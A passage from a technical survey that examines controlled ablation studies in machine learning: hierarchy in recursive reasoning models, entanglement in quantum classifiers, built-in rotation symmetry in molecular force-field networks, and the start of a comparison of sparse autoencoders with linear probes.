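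Their controlled experiments are more useful. With the number of weights held equal, separate high-level and low-level modules did slightly better than a single shared module on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and about the same on arithmetic. Ordinary training choices mattered far more. On the Game of Life, processing 8,192 examples at once gave a score of 63.2% on unfamiliar cases, while processing them in four batches before each weight update gave 37.7%. On arithmetic, changing which updates the gradient covered, but not how many, raised the score on unfamiliar cases from 17.9% to 71.2%, though with only one seed.

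Neri and colleagues also found no consistent gain on ARC-AGI-1 from adding more hierarchy, in the form of an extra intermediate state, to three recursive models. But they trained the models so little that every version solved almost nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether more hierarchy helps.

The best test of whether two states are necessary is Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. When they merged TRM's two states in the obvious way, the network solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5–57.4% of the test Sudokus. It was overfitting. They then kept one state but let its 512 channels change at different speeds. Each channel s follows

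s ← (1 − a)·s + a·o,

where o is the network's latest output. The rate a is 1 for the fastest channel, which is overwritten every time, and 1/49 for the slowest, where an output from 30 updates ago still has 54% of its original weight. The answer comes only from the slower half of the channels. During training they also varied the rates at random, so that the network couldn't depend on their exact values.

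This model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and 8.4 points on a set of other pencil puzzles, and matched it on mazes. Both models had the same data, number of weights and compute, and Glass and colleagues tuned TRM thoroughly, raising its Sudoku score to 88.3%. The Sudoku comparison uses two seeds and each model's best checkpoint. On ARC-AGI-1, the new model scored 5.4 points above TRM's published result, which is weaker evidence because they didn't rerun TRM on that benchmark.

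Wang and colleagues may therefore have been right that a slowly changing state is useful, but it doesn't need its own module. Glass and colleagues think the state helps by limiting overfitting, which has little to do with planning.

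## Quantum machine-learning models without entanglement

Removing HRM's modules showed how little the hierarchy contributed. Taking the entanglement out of a quantum machine-learning model is an even more direct test, because an ordinary computer can simulate the remaining circuit, however large it is. If the model still classifies just as well, its results didn't depend on anything that needs a quantum computer.

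### A circuit as a classifier

A *qubit* is a quantum computer's unit of memory. Its state consists of two numbers α and β, called amplitudes, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A circuit is a series of gates that change the amplitudes. In a parameterised circuit, training adjusts the angles of some gates.

Suppose one gate rotates a qubit by the input x and another rotates it by a learned angle θ. A qubit that started at 0 then has amplitudes cos((x + θ)/2) and sin((x + θ)/2). If we count outcome 0 as +1 and outcome 1 as −1, the average over many measurements is cos(x + θ). The classifier predicts one class when this average is positive and the other when it is negative. Training adjusts θ by gradient descent, as in a neural network.

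Other quantum models use the circuit only to measure how similar two inputs are. This measure is called a kernel. An ordinary algorithm, the support vector machine (SVM), then classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the training examples, with more weight on similar examples.

### What entanglement adds

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the qubits have separate states (a, b) and (c, d), these amplitudes are ac, ad, bc and bd, so the first times the last equals the product of the middle two. *Quantum Entanglement in Variational Quantum Classification for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hazmoun, Sakhi and Bennai, 2026) gives the standard example of an entangled state. Its amplitudes are 1/√2, 0, 0 and 1/√2, so the two qubits always give the same result when measured. The first amplitude times the last is ½, but the product of the middle two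 is 0, so no pair of separate states can produce this state.

Circuits create entanglement with gates that act on two qubits, such as the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if the other is 1. Without such gates, a simulator can track each qubit separately. As *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (2026) explains, this takes 2N amplitudes for N qubits, while a full simulation of an entangled circuit takes 2ᴺ. For 50 qubits, that is 100 amplitudes compared with about 10¹⁵. In that study's medical-imaging tests, circuits with and without entanglement were about equally accurate.

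The test is less informative when accuracy falls, because some entangled circuits are easy to simulate and removing gates can weaken a model for reasons unrelated to quantum physics.

### Twelve models and 160 datasets

Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld ran the largest test of this kind in *Better than classical?* (2024). They chose 11 papers partly at random from influential proposals, implemented 12 quantum models from them, and generated 160 two-class datasets from six types of task. Schuld had co-written the papers behind three of the models. One of those models was the best of the quantum neural networks, and another was usually near the bottom.

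The researchers tried every setting on a grid for each model and dataset, using five-fold cross-validation, which trains the model five times and holds out a different fifth of the data each time. One model had 108 settings, which required 540 training runs per dataset. The amount of computation limited the study to 18 qubits, and not every model ran on every dataset.

The baselines were standard versions of an MLP, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a convolutional network. Each had the best average rank in its family. By contrast, about 40% of the 55 papers in the study's literature search claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't. The quantum models also did not improve relative to the baselines as the tasks became harder, and most did badly on data that a straight boundary can separate.

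Bowles and colleagues then added models with no entanglement. The unentangled kernel ranked second among the kernel methods, behind only the classical SVM. Among the neural networks, three quantum models beat the unentangled circuit at least some of the time. To see whether entanglement was the reason, they compared each of the three with a version that had no entangling operations, on pictures of digits compressed to at most nine numbers:

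- The dressed quantum circuit, which places a circuit between two classical layers, lost no accuracy.
- The data re-uploading classifier, which feeds the input into the circuit repeatedly, lost accuracy.
- The quantum Boltzmann machine lost some accuracy.

The dressed circuit was the strongest of the three and closely followed the plain MLP on most tasks, so its classical layers may account for most of its performance. For the other two, Bowles and colleagues leave open whether a better design without entanglement could recover the lost accuracy. The data re-uploading model also lost accuracy when they removed the trainable scaling of its inputs, which is entirely classical.

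They acknowledge that compressed pictures of digits are a poor benchmark, but included them so that others could compare results. Some studies shrink the pictures to 4 by 4 pixels, which makes 70% of the test images identical to training images.

### Relying on entanglement without needing it

As with sheaf networks, removing a component from a trained model can suggest the opposite of what retraining without it shows. In *Entanglement as Memory*, Roll (2026) trained two-qubit models to remember whether a sequence began with A or B while reading irrelevant symbols. Removing the CNOT gate from the trained models lowered accuracy by 18.4 points on average. But models trained without the gate scored 100%, compared with 96.3% for those trained with it. The models trained with the gate stored the answer partly in entanglement, although the task didn't require it.

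Roll also ran the circuits on IBM quantum computers and concluded that noise destroys the entangled strategy. But on those machines the two-qubit models scored about the same without the CNOT gate (41%) as with it (39%), so the comparison doesn't show that entanglement in particular is vulnerable to noise.

### Images and quaternions

*Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (Fulton, Tsapara and Fulton, 2026) added a control that keeps the mathematics of single qubits. Quaternions are numbers with four components, and those of length 1 describe the same rotations as single-qubit gates. A quaternion layer can therefore use these rotations on an ordinary computer.

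They trained four kinds of classifier on the same fixed image features. The quantum circuits had four qubits, or eight for the richer features from a network pretrained on a large image collection. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Images and features | Ordinary layers | Quaternion layers | Circuit without entanglement | Circuit with entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
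| Handwritten digits | 93.5 | 93.6 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| Clothing | 84.6 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Colour photographs, 16 features | 40.2 | 37.9 | 35.1 | 34.9 |
| Colour photographs, 512 richer features | 47.1 | 45.8 | 41.7 | 32.5 |

Entanglement raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 points on digits and clothing, about the size of the variation between seeds. It lowered scores by 9.25 points on the richer features, but the size of this drop is uncertain because the entangled circuit's scores varied by about three points between seeds, and a single run with a third more training images reached 39.1%. The circuits scored below both classical alternatives in every row, with or without entanglement.

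The circuits and the classical layers weren't compared on equal terms. On the 16-feature tasks, the circuits had 162 trainable parameters, compared with 1,738 for the ordinary layers and 1,000 for the quaternion ones, and all their information about the ten classes had to pass through six measured numbers. The 16 features came from training the ordinary classifier, which probably favoured it, and every model used the same learning rate. The comparison between the two circuits is much fairer because they differ only in the CNOT gates.

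Some studies find a benefit from entanglement. *Exploring the Effects of Entanglement on Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) reports that adding entanglement to models that predict how fragments of pathogens bind to receptors raised a summary of test accuracy over training from 0.708 to about 0.75, but this counts only runs that passed a validation threshold. Across all runs, average test accuracy was 53–54% for every quantum design, compared with 70–75% for a classical network.

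Other claims that entanglement helps lack a control without entanglement. Sharma, Singh and Kumar (2023), in *The role of entanglement for enhancing the efficiency of quantum kernels*, reported that a fully entangled circuit beat classical algorithms at judging film reviews, but the other quantum circuits they tested were also entangled. Hazmoun and colleagues found that accuracy on breast-tumour data rose from 92.98% to 93.68% as the entangling structure became richer. However, their simplest circuit also contained entanglement, and the correlations between entanglement and accuracy were not significant.

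### Six clinical datasets

Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026) include the same breast-tumour data in a more careful comparison, *Matched but Not Better*. They compressed each patient's record to four numbers, gave every model the same inputs, and tested on the same 25 splits of each dataset. Their quantum kernel used four qubits. The table gives AUROC, which is the ROC AUC used for link prediction but on a scale from 0 to 1, so guessing gives 0.5.

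| Dataset | Best classical model | Gaussian kernel | Quantum kernel | Quantum kernel without entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Heart disease | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.897 |
| Diabetes, Pima | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| Heart-failure deaths | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.735 |
| Breast-cancer genes | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Diabetes, US survey | 0.777 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.728 |

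The unentangled kernel came within 0.01 of the best classical model on five of the six datasets, and within about 0.005 of the Gaussian kernel on all six. A simpler kernel helps to explain why it was so close to the Gaussian. Suppose each number is multiplied by a setting b, called the bandwidth, and encoded in its own qubit by a simple rotation. If two patients differ by d on that number, their similarity on that qubit is cos²(bd/2), which is close to exp(−b²d²/4) when bd is small. Multiplying the similarities over all the qubits gives approximately exp(−b²D²/4), a Gaussian kernel in which D is the ordinary distance between the patients. The kernel in the study is more complicated, but tuning also led to small bandwidths there.

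When the bandwidth was fixed at 1 instead of tuned, the quantum models' AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59, so a careless experiment can understate their performance as well as overstate it. An earlier version of Siraj and colleagues' code fixed the bandwidth at 1 and included a block of supposedly entangling gates that created no entanglement.

### Testing for equivalence

Removing entanglement did not significantly change the quantum kernel's AUROC on any dataset. This does not establish that the two versions are equal, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) stress in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

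Siraj and colleagues' comparisons of the entangled quantum kernel with the Gaussian kernel show how much this matters. None of these three differences is significant:

| Dataset | Difference in AUROC | 95% interval | Equivalent within ±0.05? | Equivalent within ±0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | −0.004 | −0.011 to +0.003 | yes | yes |
| Heart disease | −0.007 | −0.034 to +0.019 | yes | no |
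| Diabetes, US survey | −0.031 | −0.083 to +0.021 | no | no |

On the diabetes survey, the data are compatible with no difference but also with a loss of 0.08, which would be serious.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. For heart disease with a margin of 0.05, it works like this:

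1. Assume that the quantum kernel is worse by at least 0.05. The observed difference of −0.007 is 0.043 above that limit. The standard error is about 0.013, so this is more than three standard errors, and we can reject the assumption.
2. Assume that the quantum kernel is better by at least 0.05. The observed difference is 0.057 below that limit, more than four standard errors, so we can reject this too.
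3. Having rejected both, we conclude that the true difference lies within the margin.

With a margin of 0.02, the observed difference is only one standard error above the lower limit, so the test is inconclusive. (The standard error has to allow for the fact that the 25 splits share much of their training data.)

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the equivalence margin on the smallest effect of interest and fixing it in advance. Otherwise a researcher can see the results first and choose a margin just wide enough to pass. In the clinical study, the quantum and Gaussian kernels were equivalent on four of the six datasets at ±0.05, on two at ±0.02 and on none at ±0.01. Siraj and colleagues chose only the 0.05 margin before seeing results, and they say it is conventional, with no clinical basis. It is also fairly wide, because many papers would present a gain of 0.03 as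 progress.

They report no significant change when entanglement is removed, but they do not report equivalence. Entanglement gave no visible benefit, and the unentangled kernel scored higher on five of six datasets. These results do not show that entanglement has zero effect, and Liu's sheaf experiments had the same limitation.

### Are these the wrong experiments?

Defenders of quantum machine learning could argue, with some justification, that small simulated circuits on ordinary data are the wrong place to look for an advantage. An ordinary computer simulated every circuit in these benchmarks, so none of them could have shown a task that only a quantum computer can handle. The benchmarks did test whether quantum circuits have a useful inductive bias for tables and images, and the results mostly showed none. The argument also does not defend papers that claim an advantage from the same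 kind of experiment.

The case for quantum models is stronger when the data is quantum, such as states produced by a physics experiment. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) calls the picture there "already brighter", with proven and practical gains over classical processing of measurement results. The proofs often concern very large systems, so the gains also need to be tested at realistic sizes and noise levels. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) addresses this for one task, where the advantage is that the learner needs fewer examples.

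One approach for ordinary data is to look for structure that suits quantum models. In *Is data-efficient learning feasible with quantum models?*, Sakhnenko, Mendl and Lorenz (2025) built datasets tailored to quantum kernels and showed that these kernels can then need fewer training examples than classical ones, but real datasets may not have such structure. In *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data*, Leither, Lubinski and colleagues (2026) found no strong evidence of potential quantum advantage on common cancer datasets and recommended trying data with more dimensions. A persuasive result would be an entangled model beating both its retrained unentangled version and a tuned classical model on such data, by a margin that grew with the number of qubits.

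A quantum advantage could also lie in memory rather than accuracy. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) consider a machine that reads examples one at a time and discards them. They prove that for certain classification tasks with D features, a quantum computer needs memory that grows only as a power of log D, while a classical machine with memory of order D^0.99 cannot do the task. In simulations on film reviews and gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits replaced a classical memory 10,000 to a million times larger. This is a serious objection to the idea that ordinary data can't show a quantum advantage, and the accuracy comparisons above don't address it.

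However, the proof applies to an ideal machine. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) warns that getting large classical datasets into the quantum computer may take up most of the computation and reduce or remove the advantage. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to run on real hardware and count the resources used to load the data, correct errors and repeat measurements. Measurements may need to be repeated many times. When Siraj and colleagues simulated mild noise and estimated each similarity from 1,024 measurements, the quantum kernel's AUROC fell by 0.054 on average, nearly all of it because of the limited number of measurements.

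## Rotation symmetry in molecular networks

Quantum models mostly did as well on ordinary data without entanglement as with it. There is better reason to expect rotation symmetry to help in networks for molecules, because rotating a molecule in empty space doesn't change its energy. Researchers still disagree about whether to build this symmetry into a network or let the network learn it from examples.

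The networks in this section are interatomic potentials, which take the types and positions of a molecule's atoms and predict its energy and the force on each atom. Chemists need these numbers to simulate how molecules move and react. They usually get them from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is slow for large systems. In *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, Husistein and Reiher (2026) expect interatomic potentials to replace DFT as the main method for this purpose, probably within a decade.

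### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be the positions of the atoms and R a rotation. The energy E is *invariant*, which means that

E(Rx) = E(x).

The forces f are *equivariant*, which means that they turn with the molecule:

f(Rx) = R f(x).

Suppose two atoms lie along the x-axis and their stretched bond pulls the left one with force (2, 0, 0). If we turn the molecule 90 degrees counterclockwise so that it lies along the y-axis, the force on the same atom must become (0, 2, 0). A network that predicts (0.1, 1.9, 0) has a small error but also breaks the symmetry.

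Ordinary network layers easily break rotation symmetry. The common ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves a force of (2, 0, 0) unchanged. Rotating that force by half a turn gives (−2, 0, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0, 0) instead of the (−2, 0, 0) that symmetry requires.

### Building the symmetry in

The simplest way to get exact symmetry is to give the network only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates. The predicted energy is then invariant, and its slope gives equivariant forces. Forces computed this way also conserve the predicted energy, as in a Hamiltonian network. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms.

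Another way is to let each atom carry vectors and restrict how the network combines them. EGNN, a network of this kind, uses sums of the form

vᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where a small network computes the number sᵢⱼ from quantities that don't change under rotation, such as distances. Rotating the molecule turns every difference xⱼ − xᵢ into R(xⱼ − xᵢ) and leaves sᵢⱼ alone. The whole sum therefore becomes Rvᵢ, whatever the weights are.

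Vectors can't capture the orientation of some arrangements, though. If an atom has six identical neighbours at equal distances, two along each axis, the differences sum to zero. More detailed features, called spherical tensors, can capture the orientation. A feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so order 0 is a single number and order 1 is a vector. For the six neighbours, the first nonzero feature above order 0 has order 4.

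Combining these features without breaking the symmetry requires an operation called the Clebsch–Gordan tensor product. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report that the computation for a simple version grows with the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 would multiply it by 64. They say networks rarely go beyond order 4 for this reason. Faster methods exist. The network eSEN, for instance, first rotates each pair of atoms into a standard direction so that most terms of the product are zero.

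### Training on rotated copies

The alternative is *data augmentation*. During training, a program rotates each molecule at random and applies the same rotation to the correct forces. The network can then be an ordinary one, for which software and chips are optimised. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, learned the symmetry this way.

A network trained with rotation augmentation obeys rotation symmetry only approximately. Someone who needs the symmetry to hold more exactly can feed in the molecule in many orientations, rotate the predicted forces back and average them, but each extra orientation requires another prediction.

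### Scaling curves

A comparison at one size can't show which method will be better with more data or computing power. For that, researchers use a *scaling curve*, which plots a network's error at many budgets. The error L often follows a power law in the training compute C:

L = F · C^(−γ).

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −γ. For two networks, the ratio of the errors is (F₁/F₂) · C^(γ₂−γ₁). If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and the better network keeps the same relative lead at every budget. If the better network has the larger exponent, its lead grows with the budget. If it has the smaller one, its lead shrinks until the lines cross.

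Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, ran an early controlled test of this kind. Their task was to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one chosen for its similar design. Both models treated each face of an object as a token and moved every object as a rigid whole. Training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

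The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the standard transformer at every budget. The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping confidence intervals. The fitted curves suggest that the error ratio falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but given the uncertainty, the ratio could also be constant or growing.

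They also fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. With little data, the equivariant model performed far better than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed that gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model still performed better.

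The main weakness is that Brehmer and colleagues measured compute by counting theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant code used the processors less efficiently. By their fitted curve, ten times as much compute would cut the standard transformer's error by a factor of 1.85, so a tenfold difference in speed would cancel almost all of the equivariant model's lead.

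### Exponents that depend on the architecture

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached the stronger conclusion that, for molecules, the advantage of symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of graph network, each for one pass over 34 million neutral molecules from OMol25, a large collection of DFT calculations. The table's fourth column gives the share of the error that remains after a tenfold increase in compute, calculated from the exponent.

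| Network | Geometric features | Exponent γ | Error left after 10× compute | Weights in largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, no symmetry | 0.142 | 72% | 79 million |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 67% | 63 million |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among four atoms | 0.255 | 56% | 8.3 million |
| eSEN | spherical tensors up to order 4 | 0.403 | 40% | 3.7 million |

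Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted the curves against hours on identical graphics processors, and the slopes again improved from the unconstrained network to the high-order one. This answers the main objection to the 2024 study. They tuned the unconstrained network over the same 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size as EGNN and GemNet-OC. For eSEN, which needed the most compute, they used published settings.

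Augmenting the data with rotated copies of molecules did not change the unconstrained network's exponent. When trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, the network overfitted without the rotated copies. With them, its exponent returned to about 0.14, and eSEN's lead continued to grow. Adding the error on five rotated copies of each molecule to the training loss took six times as much compute per molecule, left the exponent the same and made the network perform worse for the same compute.

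It is less clear that symmetry explains the differences between the exponents. GemNet-OC uses only invariant features, yet it scaled better than EGNN, which uses equivariant vectors. GemNet-OC's messages also involve four atoms instead of two, and it included neighbours up to 10 ångströms away, compared with 6 for the others.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh support their claim by showing that raising eSEN's highest order from 2 to 4 improved the exponent. But the symmetry is built into eSEN at each of these orders, so the gain must come from the more detailed angular features, which an unconstrained network could in principle also have. A matched control would keep eSEN's features and layout but remove the restrictions on how its layers combine those features.

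### A transformer with a billion weights

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because training them became unstable at larger scales. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained one on about 4 million OMol25 molecules. The transformer received the atoms' coordinates directly, without a graph of neighbours, and learned from randomly rotated molecules. It learned to predict rounded values first, then the exact energies and forces. The paper compared it with a small eSEN trained on the same data with similar compute. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

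| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training operations | about 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. It was faster despite having far more weights, because current hardware handles its large uniform operations well.

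Kreiman and colleagues tested the symmetry by comparing the forces predicted for a rotated molecule with the rotated predictions for the original. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For a single force, 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the agreement is good but not exact. Cosine similarity does not measure errors in the size of the force.

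The transformer also learned other structure. In its early layers, atoms attended mostly to neighbours within 6 to 12 ångströms, about the range that designers of graph networks choose by hand. When Kreiman and colleagues gave the atoms an artificial order, shuffling it changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average.

These results make it hard to treat the exponents in the previous table as a general law about symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest unconstrained run used about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations by their formula. Their curves, extended to 10²⁰ operations, predict that the unconstrained network would have about 27 times eSEN's error. But Kreiman and colleagues' transformer had 1.4 times eSEN's force error and a lower energy error. The two studies used different selections of molecules and different error measures, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.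 More probably, the slow improvement is specific to the graph network that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested, or eSEN's steep curve flattens with more compute.

However, Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at only one budget. They fitted scaling curves for transformers but not for eSEN, so their study can't show whether the gap in force accuracy narrows as the budget grows.

### Rewarding symmetry during training

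A network can also learn the symmetry from an extra training loss. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer f together with a small network T that predicts how a rotation changes f's internal representation of a molecule m. The extra loss is

‖f(Rm) − T(R, f(m))‖²,

which is zero when T can work out the representation of the rotated molecule from the original one. After training, T is no longer needed, so it doesn't slow down predictions.

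The table gives force errors, in meV per ångström, after five passes through the data.

| Weights | Rotated copies only | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 |

With augmentation alone, larger transformers did worse. This was probably due to the short training or poor settings, because Kreiman and colleagues reached an error of 18.4 on the same test using augmentation and a model with a billion weights. Elhag and colleagues report only one learning rate for all sizes. Their loss also requires processing each molecule in two orientations, so the comparison doesn't control for compute.

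After 80 passes, the largest transformer with the extra loss had a force error of 14.7, slightly worse than the small eSEN's 13.0, while a medium-sized eSEN had 6.8. The transformer's energy error per atom was 1.6 meV, between the small eSEN's 2.2 and the medium one's 1.3. For these longer runs, Elhag and colleagues added the distances between atoms to the inputs, which built in part of the symmetry because rotation doesn't change distances.

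### The Point-Edge Transformer

An October 2026 study by Abbott and colleagues extends the question to quantities with more complicated symmetry than energies and forces. Their Point-Edge Transformer (PET) works on a graph of nearby atoms. Its layers have no rotation constraint, and it learns from rotated copies of the training data instead.

One experiment shows a disadvantage of building the symmetry in. Networks were trained on part of the matrix that describes the electrons in gold, using a single structure of 64 atoms, and tested on 99 other structures. Each atom's surroundings were close to the symmetric arrangement in which low-order features cancel. MACE, an equivariant network, often did no better than predicting zero on parts of the target whose order exceeded that of its features. It worked with features up to the full order, 6. PET handled every order, and the smallest PET with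 separate output layers for each order was 1.7 times as fast as a full-order MACE of the same size.

The results were closer on more practical tasks. PET's predicted infrared and Raman spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules, matched DFT with average scores of 0.994 to 0.997, compared with 0.996 for the equivariant model MACE-MDP. A small PET was faster than MACE-MDP and more accurate on the underlying electrical properties. However, MACE-MDP ran in double precision and without available acceleration software, which exaggerates PET's speed advantage.

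For electron densities, the largest PET approached NequIP-L, an equivariant network, on familiar kinds of molecules only after extra training with a better loss. NequIP-L still did better on unfamiliar ones. PET overtook it after Abbott and colleagues changed how they computed the target densities, but they had no version of NequIP-L trained on the new targets. They say the gain reflects the better targets as much as the architecture. PET's memory advantage is clearer, since one graphics processor could hold 14 times as many atoms with PET as with NequIP-L.

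### What each study held equal

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers matched.

| Study | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | data, theoretical operations | running time |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | data, hardware | range of neighbours, atoms per message, angular detail |
| Kreiman and colleagues | data, approximate training compute | weights, training procedure |
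| Elhag and colleagues, five passes | data, number of passes, transformer size | compute per pass |
| Abbott and colleagues, released models | test data, hardware for predictions | training procedure, sometimes precision |

The evidence favours building in the symmetry when the number of operations is fixed. The 2024 study is the best test of this because its two transformers were so alike. Plain networks do much better when running time or memory is the limit, and better still when using the trained model takes up most of the resources. Better software for equivariant layers could change this comparison.

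Nobody has yet shown whether the advantage of symmetry itself grows or fades with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that equivariant networks' lead grew, but the networks they compared differed in more than symmetry. Abbott and colleagues cite 2026 work by Qu, Wood and colleagues in which the benefit of physics-based inductive biases shrank or reversed as data and models grew. A more decisive experiment would train an equivariant network and its closest unconstrained counterpart at many training budgets, tune both, and plot force and energy errors against running time.

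The comparison also depends on which quantity is predicted. On OMol25, the billion-weight transformer did better on energies but worse on forces, so a study that reported only one of them could support either side.

### When approximate symmetry is enough

Abbott and colleagues rotated PET's predictions back to a common orientation and measured how much they still varied with the orientation of the molecule. This variation was a minor part of the total error for electrical properties and magnetic shielding. It was more serious for electron densities, where the orientation error in the components of order 3 and 4 was at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in the largest model.

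The practical effect of approximate symmetry depends on what chemists calculate from the density. Small errors in the density barely affect the energy, which changed with orientation by no more than the numerical noise of the calculation. They directly affect the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. For the most accurate models, the dipole moment's variation with orientation reached about half of the total error on familiar molecules. As these models improve in other ways, approximate symmetry could become the main limit on their accuracy.

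Larger models reduced the orientation error, and so did averaging several models trained with different seeds. With N models, the error fell roughly as 1/√N, so averaging eight models cut it to about 35% of its original size but took nearly eight times as much computation.

A prediction can still be inaccurate after it has been made symmetric. For one fluorine compound, PET's score on the Raman spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation, but averaging over orientations brought the spectrum no closer to DFT. Abbott and colleagues think that PET had not learned this kind of molecule well, and that its sensitivity to orientation was a symptom. In 44 of 61 poorly predicted infrared spectra, the strong peak with the largest error was one of the three peaks most sensitive to orientation, compared with 14 expected by chance. Chemists can therefore use this sensitivity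 as a warning sign of a poor prediction, which isn't possible with an exactly equivariant network.

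## Sparse autoencoders against probes and random controls

In the earlier cases, the mathematics was part of the network that made the predictions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished language model to find out which concepts the model uses. Many safety researchers worked on SAEs because they hoped to understand a model's goals or detect deception. Other researchers have since compared SAEs with simpler methods and with partly random SAEs.

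### Overlapping directions

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts.

The *superposition hypothesis* explains this by saying that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. An activation x is then a sum

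x = Σ aⱼfⱼ,

where the fⱼ are the feature directions and nearly all the strengths aⱼ are zero for any one token.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and stores three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the activation vector x with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features seem half as strong as they are. If all three are active with strength 1, their directions sum to zero, so x is zero. Overlapping storage therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

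### The autoencoder and the probe

An SAE tries to recover both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. In the standard form given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder computes a long list of numbers z, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

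Here σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction the SAE has learned for one latent. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

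Training a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. After training, another language model usually writes a short description of each latent, based on passages in which the latent is active. The training loss is lower when the autoencoder reconstructs activations accurately with few active latents, but it doesn't measure whether the model being studied uses the directions the autoencoder learns.

A *linear probe* is much simpler. It starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen and texts labelled as containing it or not. It then learns one direction w and predicts the probability that the concept is present as

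p = sigmoid(w·x + b),

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression on the model's activations. A probe can find only what someone has labelled, while an SAE might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### 113 labelled datasets

SAE latents could still help with labelled tasks. If a few latents capture the right concepts, a classifier that uses only those should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included telling whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another.

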